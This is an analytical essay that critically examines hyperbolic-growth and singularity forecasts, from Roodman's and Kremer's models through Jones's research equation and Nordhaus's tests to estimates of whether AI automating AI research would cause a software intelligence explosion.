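Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a short time dt. The term sY^r is the feedback, the part of output that society reinvests in its own growth. The term δY is a steady loss, because δ turns out to be negative. The last term is a random shock, where dW is as likely to be positive as negative and σ sets the typical size. Later growth depends on the Y that a shock leaves behind, so a disaster in one century still reduces output in the next, and an early invention of the wheel would increase it.

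Roodman chose the form of the random term for convenience, because substituting X = 1/Y^(r−1), where Y is output, turns the equation into one that financial economists use and that has an exact solution. As output grows, X falls, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. But r then also controls how quickly shocks grow with output, and he acknowledged that this may misstate how random history has been.

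His preferred data are 36 estimates of GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019, which combine McEvedy and Jones's population figures with Maddison's incomes per head. He gave the oldest values a third of the weight of modern ones. The fit gives r = 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, starting from output in 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

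The 10⁻⁶⁹ probability assumes the equation is right. At today's output, the feedback term is so much larger than the losses and shocks that almost no sequence of bad luck can overcome it. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the equation is wrong would matter far more than 10⁻⁶⁹. The eight years likewise cover only the uncertainty of the median within this model and these data. Roodman also reported results for other choices of data, which move the date by more than eight years.

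| Data | Exponent r | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 1.55 | 2047 |
| Preferred data, early output lowered by up to 63% | 1.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, early output raised by up to 170% | 1.62 | 2043 |
| From one million BC, one value per decade after 1950 | 1.63 | 2041 |
| From one million BC, yearly values after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BC, ending in 2000 | 1.60 | 2031 |
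| From 10,000 BC, ending in 2000, DeLong's estimates | 1.52 | 2022 |

If the ancient figures are all much too high or all much too low, the estimated date changes by only a few years. Using yearly instead of ten-yearly values after 1950 changes it by 19 years, although both series cover the same period. Roodman suspected that the yearly figures contain short booms and slumps that cancel out, and that these lead the model to underestimate the feedback.

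The starting year also affects the estimated chance that growth never takes off. In the fit that begins in one million BC, with yearly modern data, a world that starts from the output of that time has a 98% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. In the preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BC, the chance of never taking off is about one in six billion. Roodman thought the first result could mean either that humanity was very lucky or that a single equation can't describe both the era before language and the one after it.

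Roodman's model predicts growth from the level of output and ignores how fast the economy is already growing. Without the shocks, a singularity in 2047 with r = 1.55 implies growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate and keeping r at 1.55 puts the singularity in 2068, more than two standard errors later. Tom Davidson reported in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of world output growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

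Roodman checked how well the model predicted each observation from the one before. Most fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted range. When he refitted the model for each observation using only earlier data, the values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were higher than predicted, and those since 1960 were lower. With data to 1700, for example, the model gave a probability of about 0.1 to output as high as that of 1820. The misses are moderate, but consecutive ones tend to be in the same direction. After 1960 the percentiles fell with every observation, because growth repeatedly fell short of the predicted acceleration. If the model were right, the misses would be independent. Shocks persist longer than even this equation allows, so its standard error is still too small.

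The fit for population gave a median date of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, whereas Johansen and Sornette found a date near 2052 for both population and output. Roodman didn't expect infinite output in any year. When he simulated an economy whose production used up a stock of natural resources, output took off and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that forecasters who expect growth of 2.5% or less for the rest of the century should allow for large changes in either direction.

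### Garfinkel's objection and the replies

Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020) questions whether history shows smooth hyperbolic growth at all. Growth may instead have accelerated in a few separate episodes, above all the farming and industrial revolutions, with no steady speed-up in between. Growth is slow at first and fast later in both accounts, so a hyperbola will pass near the data in either case. The accounts differ about growth during the farming era, for which the evidence is poorest.

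Garfinkel fitted a power law for the growth rate to population estimates up to 1700. The exponent, which corresponds to r − 1, came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, so the data from before the industrial revolution can't rule that out. But they rule out the value of about 1 found in 1960, and Roodman's 0.55 lies just outside the range. Garfinkel added that the data are unreliable, so failing to find acceleration in them proves little.

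Garfinkel also gave historical reasons for expecting separate eras of growth. Human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers, while farming economies grew by clearing land, breeding crops and animals, and improving their methods through practice. Industrial economies had fossil fuels, organised research and modern institutions. In the twentieth century, some countries grew much faster once they removed an obstacle such as bad government, and something similar could have happened to the whole world. The rapid growth after 1500 owed a lot to potatoes and maize from the Americas, which Garfinkel saw as a one-off. If growth was not hyperbolic, he thought it was most likely irregular within each era, with a rough ceiling on its rate.

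The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that if output grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have risen about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before year 0, far more than it did. Even if output only doubled between year 0 and 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold rise. Roodman's figures imply about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, and McEvedy and Jones put the population in year 1 at 170 million, a rise of about 42-fold. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point, but this doesn't show that it sped up smoothly. A single switch from Hanson's hunting mode to his farming mode, around 4700 BC, is also consistent with the smaller rise.

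Christiano also argued that a theory with many unexplained jumps doesn't support expecting steady growth. If accelerations come at random, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, the next could come within a few doublings of output. His conclusion from history was "maybe, maybe not", and he thought neither account of the past would change it much.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether r is 2, although any r above 1 leads to a singularity. He also objected that neither side could say how well a curve fits without stating how the errors behave. A forecaster who writes output only as "curve plus error" can fit any curve, because the error term absorbs whatever is left. He accepted that growth may well have come in episodes, since his own model could not explain them as mere noise. But he argued that Hanson's modes also lead to a singularity if they continue, because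 a mode that doubles output in days could give way to the next within days.

Garfinkel's point is the strongest objection to the estimated date. If growth came in two or three jumps, the data contain no t* to estimate, and we can only guess the chance of another jump from a handful of past ones. Roodman and Christiano defend the possibility of another acceleration in their replies, but neither reply justifies the 2047 date.

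### How the date moves as data arrive

Another way to check a singularity date is to fit the same curve to data that end in different years. When Roodman extended his data by 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, his estimate moved 16 years later, from 2031 to 2047.

The same thing happens with a plain hyperbola and a short series. In 1990 dollars, Maddison's estimates of GWP are $247 billion in 1500, $329 billion in 1600, $371 billion in 1700, $694 billion in 1820, $1.1 trillion in 1870, $2.7 trillion in 1913, $5.3 trillion in 1950, $13.8 trillion in 1970 and $36.7 trillion in 2000. Roodman's figure for 2019 is $73.6 trillion. The table gives the least-squares fit of K/(t* − t)^(1/(r−1)) to these values in logarithms, with K, t* and r all free. The 95% range assumes independent errors.

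| Last year of data | Exponent r | Fitted t* | 95% range for t* | Years from last data to t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.91 | 1976 | 1962–2006 | 26 |
| 1970 | 1.84 | 1985 | 1979–1997 | 15 |
| 2000 | 1.61 | 2020 | 2009–2040 | 20 |
| 2019 | 1.52 | 2041 | 2029–2063 | 22 |

The first two ranges ended years ago, and the range from the 1970 data excludes both later estimates. The exponent falls as the estimated date gets later because of the trade-off between them. The starting year also affects the estimate. Adding Maddison's figures for the years 1 and 1000 to the full series moves t* from 2041 to 2030.

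Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's estimates to list the doublings of world output since year 0. They took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that more than 20. Output has kept rising to levels at which the fitted curve requires much faster growth, but growth has not sped up. The curve fitted to data through 2019 implies growth of about 9% a year at the end of the data, against an actual 3.7%, so each new observation moves t* later.

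In these fits, the time remaining until t* has grown from 15 years to 22 since 1970. If output followed a hyperbola, t* would stay fixed and the time remaining would shrink by ten years every decade.

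## Looking for a mechanism: population, ideas and growth

World output accelerated for centuries, then stopped accelerating around 1970. Fitting a curve to the data doesn't explain either change. Phenomenological extrapolation continues a curve because it fits, with no account of what produces the growth. Roodman's forecast is largely of this kind, because he estimated the strength of the feedback in his equation from the same output series that he extended. Mechanism-based extrapolation continues a curve because a stated cause produces that shape and its strength can be measured.

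A physicist can predict a nuclear chain reaction without extrapolating from past explosions. Each fission of uranium-235 releases between two and three neutrons, and laboratory measurements give the chance that one of them splits another nucleus. If each fission causes more than one further fission on average, the reaction grows exponentially. It ends when the hot metal has expanded so far that too many neutrons escape. The mechanism explains the shape of the curve, has parts the physicist can measure separately, and shows what will stop the growth.

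The 1960 population equation had a mechanism of sorts, the argument about coalitions, but nobody could measure a coalition's strength except by fitting the curve. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a better candidate in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which derived almost the same hyperbola from assumptions about inventors and food.

### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

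Any number of people can use an idea at once. Inventing an iron plough costs the same whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. If every person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. With A for the level of technology, N for population and q for research productivity per person, Kremer wrote

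(dA/dt)/A = qN.

Technology in turn limits how many people can live. Output is Y = AN^α, where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is therefore A/N^(1−α). Kremer followed Malthus in assuming that population grows when income is above some subsistence level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. If population adjusts at once, income stays at ȳ, and

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

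With α at two thirds, population rises as the cube of technology, so a 10% improvement supports 33% more people. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Substituting qN for the growth rate of technology gives

(dN/dt)/N = qN/(1−α), or dN/dt = [q/(1−α)]N².

This is the feedback equation with r = 2, close to the 2.01 estimated in the 1960 fit. If technology had instead improved at a constant rate that didn't depend on the number of people, population would have grown exponentially.

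The model's prediction applies to the world as a whole, or to places that have no contact with each other. It doesn't predict that populous countries grow faster today, since ideas cross borders. Kremer's example was Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from at least as many inventors.

### A million years of population growth

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, relating the population growth rate in each period to the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with growth 0.52 percentage points higher per year. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and explained 92% of the variation. The table compares the line with the population estimates he used and also includes 2023.

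| Start of period | Population (billions) | Growth on Kremer's line (% a year) | Estimated growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1000 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 |

Continued from the 1960 population, the line would reach infinity in 2023, three years before von Foerster's date.

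The fit is weaker than the 92% suggests. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, which he thought correct, the figure fell to 62%. His earliest numbers, for the time before 10,000 BC, came from a 1960 magazine article by Edward Deevey. Hanson objected that these estimates never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and were given without sources. Deevey estimated the world population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million, while McEvedy and Jones estimated 7 million. In Deevey's series, growth falls from 0.07% a year before 4000 BC to 0.01% afterwards, although the population had by then grown sixteenfold. That contradicts the model, but Kremer's regression on Deevey's figures still explained 98% of the variation, because the large growth rates of recent centuries determine the fitted line.

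The line fits the early farming era badly. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BC, it gives about 5 million in AD 1, while Kremer's main series has 170 million. From AD 1 to 1600 the population grew about half as fast as the line implies. This burst of growth after the invention of farming, followed by a lull, is closer to Garfinkel's separate episodes than to a single hyperbola.

Kremer anticipated some of this. He worried that the estimates reflected their compilers' theories, but argued that McEvedy and Jones had a different theory from his, in which population jumps after a major invention and then levels off. He also noted that growth had sped up long before industrialization, from under 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% by AD 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600. This is good evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show that the growth rate was ever proportional to population.

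### Five lands cut off by the sea

When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treated this as a natural experiment. If all five started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest by 1500.

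The order matched the prediction. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Australia's people were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if land area were unrelated to technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

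He also calculated the population densities that his equation predicts, after choosing q/(1−α) to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

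The model correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania hardly grew in 11,500 years, but its figure for the Americas is six times too low. Matching the Old World also took a value of q/(1−α) more than six times the regression estimate. The match is sensitive to the starting density, because a hyperbola magnifies small errors near its singularity. If the starting density had been 1% higher, the model's Old World population would have become infinite before 1500; if it had been 1% lower, the density in 1500 would have been 1.9 instead of 4.85. Estimates of the population in 10,000 BC are much less precise than that, ranging from 4 million to 10 million.

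The ranking is harder to dismiss than the densities, but it is only one ordering of five places that differed in more than size. Jared Diamond later argued that Eurasia's lead came largely from its many plants and animals suitable for farming. Larger lands tend to have more such species, so land area could predict technology even if the number of inventors didn't matter. Tasmanians also lost skills their ancestors had, such as making bone tools. In Kremer's equation, technology can only rise, though he suggested in a footnote that very small populations might forget skills faster than they invent them.

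Still, this comparison tests the mechanism on evidence from outside the population curve, a test that none of the purely statistical fits to population or output had.

### How extra output stopped becoming extra people

Kremer's basic model has population adjusting at once, which no real population can do. In the fuller version, population grows at a rate n(y) that depends on income per person, y. Income then changes at the rate

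(dy/dt)/y = qN − (1−α)n(y).

Better technology raises income, and extra people lower it. As long as population growth keeps pace, the two effects nearly cancel, and technical progress leads to more people who are about as poor as before. But technology improves faster as the population N rises, so the population has to grow ever faster to hold income down, and there is a limit to how fast it can grow. Kremer assumed that the population growth rate n(y) rises with income among the poor, peaks, and then falls. Once technology improves too fast for even the peak growth rate to offset, income rises past the peak and population growth slows.

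World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year. Kremer's regression line predicts that rate at a population of about 4.4 billion, which the world reached in 1980. His mechanism therefore implies that hyperbolic growth had to end by about then, even if nobody had chosen to have fewer children.

In practice the loop had started to break much earlier, during what demographers call the demographic transition. Death rates in north-western Europe began to fall around 1800. Birth rates there followed about a century later, though earlier in France, and birth rates in much of Asia and Latin America fell from the 1960s and 1970s. Populations grew unusually fast between the fall in deaths and the fall in births, which is why the estimated growth in 1960 is above Kremer's line. One explanation for the fall in births, in work that Kremer cites, is that higher wages make time spent on children more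 costly.

In Maddison's figures, world output rose 6.7-fold and population 4.5-fold between AD 1 and 1820, so about four fifths of the growth in output, measured in logarithms, went to supporting more people. Between 1970 and 2019, output rose 5.3-fold and population 2.1-fold, so the share was less than half. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that growth theory together with the demographic transition can account for both the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150 years.

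### Jones and the rising cost of ideas

Steady growth is still hard to reconcile with Kremer's basic equation. World population more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, so by the equation technology should have been improving more than twice as fast in 1990 as in 1950. But growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, was constant or slowing over the same period.

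The economist Charles Jones had offered a solution in 1992, in a more general research equation:

dA/dt = qN^ψ A^φ.

Here ψ measures how much extra people add to research, and φ measures how far existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. The basic model has both equal to 1. Jones thought φ was below 1, so that each proportional improvement in technology takes more research than the last. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of qN^ψ/A^(1−φ). This is constant only if the top and bottom grow at the same rate, so if population grows at a rate n, technology settles into growth at

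ψn/(1−φ).

In semi-endogenous growth models, research produces growth, but population growth sets the long-run rate. Doubling the share of people who do research raises the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate.

Jones's equation also shows that acceleration depended heavily on output raising population. While technology limits population, A is proportional to N^(1−α), and the feedback exponent for population is r = 1 + ψ − (1−α)(1−φ). Kremer chose ψ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5, which give r = 2 for the past and technology growth of 2% a year when population grows at 1%. If population is constant, the same research equation becomes dA/dt proportional to A^0.4. The feedback exponent is then 0.4 for technology, compared with 2 for population in the past, and growth is slower than exponential even though people do research in the same way.

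The best-known measurement of φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divided the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. In the United States the number of researchers rose 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth fell, so growth per researcher dropped by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Maintaining Moore's law came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in growth per researcher for crop yields and medicine.

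The cause of this decline is somewhat uncertain. Much research aims at products whose benefits productivity statistics don't capture, and researchers duplicating one another's work would produce the same decline as ideas becoming harder to find. Kremer thought φ might still be 1 and the steady postwar growth might reflect temporary conditions. But the decline is so large, and appears in so many fields, that φ = 1 is hard to defend for the modern period.

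For the whole economy, the measurements imply that 1−φ is about 3.1 if ψ is 1. With that value, growth fades quickly once the number of researchers stops rising. If technology improves by 1% a year now, it would improve by only 0.24% a year after a century of constant research effort, compared with 0.6% using Kremer's φ. The slowdown is worse if population falls, as the United Nations expects it to after the 2080s. If the number of researchers fell by 0.5% a year from today, technology would improve by about 90% in total and then stop. Jones made this argument in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Countries can postpone the slowdown by putting more of their people into research, but unless something other than people can do research, this works only until nearly everyone who could be a researcher is one.

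With the same measurement of 3.1 for 1−φ, and α at two thirds, Kremer's loop gives an r of 0.97, which means exponential growth at best. If land received a tenth of farm income instead of a third, r would be 1.7 and growth would be hyperbolic. Whether the mechanism produced a hyperbola in the past therefore depends on conditions in ancient farming, or on whether research was easier then, and both are hard to measure.

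### Nordhaus's warning signs

Nordhaus, whose computing data appeared earlier, asked what an economy would look like if information technology were about to accelerate its growth. In his model, computers and software improve by 10% a year and firms can easily use them in place of workers. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which he sets at 1.25. At that value, when information capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use 1.25% more of it per worker, so its share of income rises. As the share approaches 100%, machines that make better machines come to dominate the economy.

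In Nordhaus's simulation, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, not a hyperbola. Nordhaus used "Singularity" to mean growth of more than 20% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1, growth instead falls towards that of the slowest-growing input, however fast computers improve.

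Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed seven signs that should appear beforehand and checked each against American data.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year on average from 1949 to 2014, and no faster after 1990 | Negative |
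| Capital takes a growing share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a rising rate | Down 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows faster than output | It grew more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | From about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
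| Wages grow faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

He later added a direct check on the elasticity. Published estimates were close to 1 and could not show whether the elasticity was above or below 1. Nordhaus (2021), the journal version, kept the tentative conclusion that the singularity was not near.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, noted that four of the six signs on the production side pointed the wrong way. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* was less sure that the tests could settle much, and thought that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-term data and a very particular model of technological change. The commenter also found it plausible that population growth had driven past acceleration and would not do so again. The hundred-year figures are also weaker than they look, because they extend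 the two rising shares in straight lines. In Nordhaus's own model, capital accumulates faster and faster, and its share of income would not follow a straight line.

Bad measurement could hide an acceleration, but Nordhaus estimated that counting the unpaid value of the internet would add only about 0.04 percentage points a year to growth since 1995. Kurzweil put the value of social media to American users at over a trillion dollars a year, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Even that is only about 5% of the country's output, which adds about a third of a percentage point a year to growth when spread over 15 years.

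The data behind the seven tests end between 2012 and 2014, before the present boom in AI. FAI checked growth up to 2024 and found that annual growth in American output had exceeded 3.5% only twice since 2002, in 2004 during a housing boom and in 2021 after the pandemic recession. FAI also fitted a simple model to quarterly growth since late 2020 to see what would count as a break from the trend. By that model, growth at an annual rate of 5% in a single quarter of 2027 would be within the normal range, and 10% would be far outside it.

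The signs to look for also depend on the mechanism. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which using machines produces data that improve the machines. Alone, data and capital can each produce only finite growth, but together they can make output infinite at a finite date. This doesn't require Nordhaus's elasticity to be above 1, so an estimate below 1 would rule out his route to explosive growth but not this one.

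### Before and after the fact

Looking for a mechanism would have helped in 1960, because anyone who asked how extra output led to extra people would have watched birth rates and incomes instead of total population. Japan's births had already fallen from about 4.5 per woman in 1947 to about 2 in 1957, and the demographer Frank Notestein had set out a theory of the demographic transition in 1945. In 1958 the United Nations, which projected births and deaths separately, forecast a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000. The hyperbola's error for that year was several times larger than the UN's.

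But the signs in 1960 were mixed. Americans were getting richer and having more children, about 3.6 per woman, whereas n(y) requires fertility to fall at high incomes. A forecaster who trusted the postwar baby boom could have used the same kind of model to predict that the loop would stay closed.

Kremer published thirty years after the growth rate had peaked, so he knew what his model had to explain. He gave n(y) a falling section because fertility had fallen, and he chose ψ and φ so that a single pair of values would match both the ancient acceleration and steady modern growth. The population series alone can't show that more people speed up technological progress. Kremer found that ψ = 0 and φ = 4, which would mean that technology accelerates by itself and the number of inventors doesn't matter, fit the old data just as well. He ruled this out with modern evidence, because doubling technology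 would then raise its growth rate eightfold, and nothing like that happened after the war.

A forecaster therefore needs evidence for a mechanism beyond its plausibility and its fit to the curve. Kremer's account has some support from evidence on separated land masses, which he didn't use to fit the curve, and Jones's has some from counts of researchers. The 1960 coalition argument had no such support.

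## Testing the mechanism for AI that speeds up AI research

Kremer's loop broke when extra output stopped leading to extra people. AI might restore it, because a company with better AI software can run more AI systems on the same chips, and those systems could provide more research labour to improve AI further. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Whether one would follow depends on how much each improvement adds to the next, which economists have recently begun to estimate.

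### Doublings that take half as long each time

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early model of this loop in 1985, and Ord gives a simple version of it. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems do all the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling, the AI systems run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. The doubling times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite in the model. Since each doubling takes half as long as the last, the feedback exponent is 2.

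*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) adds a stage in which people still do the engineering. In its illustration, people start 100 times as capable as machines, whose capability doubles every 18 months. The machines catch up after ten years and take over their own design, and their capability becomes infinite 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the initial gap would move that date by only five years.

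The form of the feedback matters far more. If the growth rate of AI rises only with the logarithm of its level, as in Kurzweil's formula, there is no singularity. Kendiukhov pointed out that we cannot tell which form will hold from the period when humans do the research, because any form can match today's growth rate with a suitable constant. Decades of steady progress by human researchers therefore provide almost no evidence about what will happen once AI does the research.

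### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, although Moore's law has needed far more researchers over time. Recent models correct this with Jones's research equation, which Ord writes as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI software (how much useful work a given amount of computing produces), L is research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers working at once speeds up progress by only 62%. The exponent β, which is 1 − φ in the previous section's notation, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same number of researchers produce.

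With a fixed number of people, growth then fades, as in Jones's model. But if AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C is constant, the feedback exponent is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

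| λ | β | Feedback exponent | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −1.1 | 4.3 times as long |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 times as long |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The same |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.81 times as long |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 times as long |

The top row uses the value of β that Bloom and his colleagues' measurements imply for the whole American economy. If AI research had the same β, progress would slow down even with complete automation. An explosion therefore requires ideas in AI software to get harder to find much more slowly than ideas in the economy as a whole.

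Ord notes that because A measures efficiency, this equation describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, not in intelligence. The equation may understate what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

### Why the rounds must get shorter

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next. Ord therefore counts rounds of the feedback loop. If A_n is the level after n rounds, the next level is A_n + f(A_n).

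If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the solution to the continuous equation becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the loop instead takes one unit of time per round, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is roughly double exponential, as with other hyperbolas that advance in fixed steps. However strong the feedback is, a fixed round length rules out a singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

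That leaves the length of the rounds, the generation time. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the amount it adds. Ord's theorem says that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the round lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite time, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the round lengths add up to a finite time, infinitely many rounds finish by then, and growth becomes infinite as long as the gains do not shrink too fast. Very large gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly, because if the round lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any date.

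In one of two contrasting loops that Ord describes, the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. If the first round takes a month, these four rounds take about two months. But the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, grows without limit, so A is finite at every date.

In the other loop, the rounds are only slightly shorter. The nth round takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds just 1/n to A. The rounds add up to about 100.6 months, so A becomes infinite after a little over eight years. Halfway through that time, A has gained only about 70. By then the loop has run nearly 10³⁰ times, and each round lasts about 10⁻²⁴ seconds.

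No laboratory could run such a loop, and Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get anywhere near zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training run of a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but Ord expects gains from that alone to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

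He concludes that real feedback loops usually produce super-exponential growth without a singularity, which is rare in smooth equations. In the scenario he finds plausible, growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. Automation then shortens each round of the feedback loop, and growth is super-exponential while the rounds keep getting shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it levels off when the software nears its limits. A hyperbola could fit the super-exponential phase well and still give a meaningless date for a singularity.

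Progress could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year.

### Estimates of the return to AI research

Economists usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research effort. This ratio is above 1 exactly when the feedback exponent is above 1, and it is easier to measure. When software improves at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software, so the ratio is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. If software doubles twice in the time it takes research effort to double once, the return is 2.

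In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison with data from several fields. They put the most weight on language models, whose training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). The amount of text a model of given quality could process per dollar doubled about every 3.6 months, though part of that gain came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They chose a doubling time of six months for the efficiency of both training and running models, and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing.

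Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the return for three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21, so only the third excludes a return below 1.

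Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated what these estimates would imply after full automation. They averaged the central values to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give a feedback exponent of 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, at which point a year of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

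The estimate of 1.40 for λ is odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress 2.6-fold, whereas duplicated effort should make λ less than 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the ratio λ/β the same makes β 0.72 and the exponent 1.28, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months. Setting λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 gives an exponent of 0.99, and progress never speeds up. The data constrain the ratio better than either λ or β alone, so keeping the ratio is the fairer of the two adjustments, and it gives a slower explosion. But the length of any explosion depends on numbers that the estimates barely determine.

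Chan and colleagues list other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published in each area, which may leave out those in neighbouring fields. The estimates also use training efficiency, although running efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can deploy. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, but Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers once AI matches experts, if it needs as much computing power to run as AI does today. Nobody has observed how progress changes when a workforce of thousands grows that much.

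Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, after full automation, software efficiency can improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching its limits. That range is an input to the simulation, not a measurement.

### Computing power and slow experiments

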